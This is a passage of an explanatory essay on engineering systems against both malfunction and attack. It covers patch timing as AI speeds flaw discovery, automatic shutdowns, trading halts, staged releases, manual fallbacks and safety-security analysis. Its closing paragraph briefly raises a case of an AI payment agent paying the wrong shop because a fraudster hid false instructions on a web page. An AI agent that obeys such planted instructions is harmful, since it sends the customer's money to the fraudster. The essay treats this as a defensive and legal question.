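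Studies that remove nodes also leave out a common kind of malfunction, in which a faulty device stays connected and disrupts the rest of the network. If the device at El Dorado had stopped working completely in November 2026, the FAA would probably have lost one remote radio site. Instead, it flooded the network with messages, which did far more harm. Protecting the busiest sites is a good defence against sabotage, but a network also needs limits on what even its least important device can send to the rest.

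### Patches that break things

A patch closes a hole that attackers could use, but it also changes a working system. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, rushed to protect its customers from a newly discovered flaw in a popular web-programming tool. One of its changes exposed an old bug, and for about 25 minutes Cloudflare failed to deliver traffic for 28% of the applications it served, according to its *Code Orange* (2025).

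This conflict sharpened in 2026, when AI began finding flaws faster than companies could safely fix them. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age*. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at a security company, said in the same article that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

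Waiting to install a patch gives attackers time to exploit the flaw it fixes. Breeden warned that they can find the flaw by working backwards from the released patch. Google said in November that attackers were using AI to study updates and build attacks without human involvement, the Los Angeles Times reports.

Whether a bank should test a security patch before installing it depends on the risk of an outage and the risk of an attack. If an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing a £1 million outage, and a week of testing cuts that to 0.1%, testing saves £9,000 on average. If an attack through the unpatched flaw would cost £5 million, the bank should wait only if the chance of such an attack during that week is below 0.18%.

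For most flaws the chance is probably lower than that. Companies and researchers had disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026 by late November, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. The chance for any one bank is lower still, because it may not have the affected software and attackers may not choose it. But the count leaves out attacks nobody noticed, and a flaw in a system that faces the public internet is much more dangerous than the average one. It makes sense to patch those systems within hours and to test most other patches properly.

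Fixes also seem to be getting worse. The security firm Terra found that the share of open-source fixes reported as broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5% to 2.3% after March 2026, according to ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’*. Closer inspection may explain part of that rise, since Terra thinks fixes for the most exploited flaws look worse partly because more researchers study them. A company that installs a broken fix risks an outage and remains vulnerable.

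In ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*, Rik Ferguson of the security firm Forescout says companies have to ask whether they can apply fixes much faster without disrupting their business. This will be hardest for companies that do not know which machines they own or cannot test updates safely. They can sometimes cut off access to a vulnerable machine to give themselves more time to fix it. A supermarket, for example, could take its freezer controllers off the public internet in an afternoon without changing any of their software.

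### Stopping safely

Designers often make a machine stop when it meets something it cannot handle. This limits the harm from a malfunction, but it also means that anyone who can create the right conditions can halt the service without taking control of the machine, as someone did to the Polish trains. Before August 2023, an airline employee who knew about the fault in Britain's flight-plan converter might have been able to stop the converter with a single flight plan.

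Removing the automatic stop would usually be worse. In 2017 a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down unexpectedly because its safety controllers had detected a mismatch in their own software. Investigators found that intruders had been tampering with the controllers, which were meant to prevent explosions and leaks of poisonous gas. The plant lost some production, but the shutdown exposed the intruders before they could do anything worse.

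Engineers can reduce false stops by requiring several sensors to agree. If a sensor gives a false alarm on 1% of days, a plant that relies on it alone will stop needlessly three or four times a year. With three independent sensors and a rule that two must agree, this happens about once in nine years. But an attacker who can reach all three sensors through the same network can still stop the plant at will. To prevent that, engineers have to make the system check where each signal comes from, or keep two of the sensors off the network.

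It also helps to stop as small a part of the system as possible. If a bank freezes one suspicious account by mistake, the harm is limited, and an attacker who wants to halt the whole bank that way has to trigger thousands of freezes.

### Trading halts

Price moves trigger trading halts whatever the cause, so halts can help against malfunction, manipulation and interaction failures. Under rules that American exchanges adopted after the flash crash of 2010, trading in all shares normally pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. These halts took effect four times in March 2020, when the pandemic drove prices down. During a pause, a firm can switch off a faulty program, and traders can check whether alarming news is true.

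A halt does not prevent harm from price moves too small to trigger it. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. American shares fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. The fall was far too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but anyone who sold at the bottom lost money. Navinder Sarao's spoofing moved prices by much less each time.

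Trading halts can also make a fall worse if traders expect them. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and an early close after 7%. Investors who feared being unable to sell rushed to do so before prices reached the limit, and on 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. The two limits were so close together that the first pause mostly prompted people to sell before the second. A manipulator who had bet on a fall could exploit the same rush by pushing prices towards a limit.

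### Staged releases

A staged release limits the damage from a bad update whether a programmer made a mistake in it or an intruder tampered with it. After its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare called its plan for limiting such damage "Fail Small".

Unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, an intruder can plan around a staged release. In 2020 attackers hid a program in updates to network software from the American company SolarWinds. The program lay inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a trial of a day or two on a small group would have shown nothing wrong. The same trial would have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty file within minutes.

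Staged releases also give attackers more time to exploit a flaw before every customer has the security patch. If a company releases a patch to a new group of customers each day for four days, the last group waits three days longer than the first, while attackers may already be studying the patch. A company can reasonably shorten the stages for a flaw that attackers are using, as long as it still tries the patch on a few machines first.

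### Working by hand and starting again

Staff who can work by hand are useful whether a malfunction or an attack has stopped the machine. In December 2015 attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. The companies were in some ways lucky that their equipment was old enough to need people who knew how to operate it manually.

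The attackers also interfered with the recovery. They flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the blackout, and they damaged equipment that operators would have used to restore power remotely. A fallback against malfunction needs to be ready and practised, and one that also protects against attack must be out of the attacker's reach. For example, a hospital should not store the only copy of its instructions for working on paper in the computers that an attack could disable.

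Engineers can often recover from an ordinary software fault by going back to the version that worked the day before, but after a break-in they may not know which machines the intruder changed or when. Breeden asks whether important financial firms should have to be able to rebuild core systems quickly from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything on empty computers from trusted copies. A bank with 2,000 servers and staff who can rebuild 40 an hour would need 50 hours, and longer if the staff had never rehearsed. The copies must also be older than the break-in, because if an intruder was inside for a month, last week's backup may contain a program the intruder hid.

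She also raises the possibility of requiring completely separate fail-over systems, which take over when the main ones stop. Separate buildings protect against fire, but protecting against a software fault or an intruder also requires different software and passwords. The separate system still needs up-to-date balances, and a link that copies payments within a second will copy false ones too. The bank therefore needs to keep some older records that the link cannot alter.

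Her third suggestion is for one bank to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. She models this on Power Banking, a programme Ukraine launched in 2022 so that selected branches with their own electricity and communications could serve the public through long blackouts. Such an arrangement would have helped Chase's customers in November 2026, even though no attack was involved. But the second bank would need to know how much each customer could withdraw, and would have to protect that information from thieves.

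Breeden poses these proposals as questions and gives no costs. They are probably better value than a defence against a single threat, because a firm can use them after a faulty patch, a break-in or a failure at a supplier. They do little about harm that has already happened, since rebuilding a system does not recover stolen identities.

### Starting from what must never happen

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and William Young argue that engineers should analyse safety and security together, instead of leaving accidents to one group of specialists and attacks to another. They would start with the losses an organisation cannot accept and ask which states of the system lead to them, whatever the cause.

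For a supermarket, one such loss is spoiled food, and the state that must never occur is a full freezer staying warm for more than an hour. Engineers next look for commands that could cause that state. The controller might start a defrost when it should not, fail to turn the cooling back on, do either at the wrong time, or let a defrost run too long. The engineers consider the possible reasons last, including a stuck timer, a technician's typing mistake and an intruder.

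One defence is a simple thermostat, wired directly to the heater and with no network connection, that cuts the heating at a set temperature. It would work against the stuck timer and the typing mistake, and would probably have prevented much of the damage in French supermarkets in October 2026. Starting from the ways food can be ruined in a freezer also keeps the analysis manageable, because there are only a few of them, while there may be thousands of ways into a supermarket's network.

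Leveson (2020) stresses in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* that neither safety nor security is the same as reliability. A freezer that carries out every defrost command is reliable, and the attackers in France depended on that reliability. Netkachova and Bloomfield write in *Security Informed Safety*, "If it's not secure, it's not safe." A car's brakes may fail less than once in 100 million hours of normal use, but they are not safe if a stranger can switch them off by radio.

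*SAFE and Secure* describes a later method that classifies problems by their immediate effect on a component, separately from their cause. If a message reaches a train's brakes two seconds late, the train travels just as far whether the network was busy or somebody delayed the message on purpose. So the designer can decide what the brakes should do about late messages without knowing why they are late.

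Young and Leveson reported that their safety method had found more ways for systems to go wrong than older methods had, apparently with less work. Leveson developed the method, so they had an interest in that result, and engineers had only begun to try the security version at the time. The basic reasoning is still sound for cases like the freezer, where one simple device blocks the harm. It helps less with a bank transfer, because a forged payment order and a genuine one may put the bank's computers in the same state.

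### What still depends on intent

If a system has ten weak points and each has a 1% chance of causing an accident in a given year, fixing nine of them reduces the yearly risk from about 10% to 1%. A determined attacker will look for the tenth. Fixing the nine still makes an attack slower and more expensive, but nobody can calculate the remaining risk of an attack from how often the tenth has failed by accident. Young and Leveson accept that engineers must consider deliberate causes, but want them to do so later in the analysis. This is reasonable as long as the engineers do not then treat the attacker as one more random fault.

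Deterrence works only on people. A court can fine a trader for spoofing or send a thief to prison, and others may decide not to try the same thing. Punishing a technician for an honest mistake, such as a wrong setting, may make the next technician slower to report one. Airlines in many countries therefore protect staff who report honest errors, but not those who do harm deliberately.

The response to an incident also depends on its cause. After a malfunction, a company should usually restart the service quickly and tell others what went wrong, so that they can look for the same fault. After an attack, it may have to keep damaged computers as evidence, change every password and delay publishing the details until other companies have fixed the same weakness. A company that treats an attack as a malfunction may restart its systems while the intruder still has access to them.

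Whether an insurer pays can depend on intent. After the NotPetya attack, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. Several refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war and governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack. An American appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. The insurers could not have raised that argument if a faulty update had done the same damage.

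British payment rules also treat fraud and error differently. Under rules that took effect in October 2024, a customer whom a fraudster tricks into sending a payment within the UK can usually get back up to £85,000. A customer who mistypes an account number has no such guarantee, even if the stranger who receives the money keeps it. The same division could arise when AI agents make payments. If an agent pays the wrong shop because it misread a web page, the customer may have a complaint against the agent's maker. If the agent pays the wrong shop because a fraudster hid false instructions on the page, the customer could suffer the same loss but have a claim against the bank instead.
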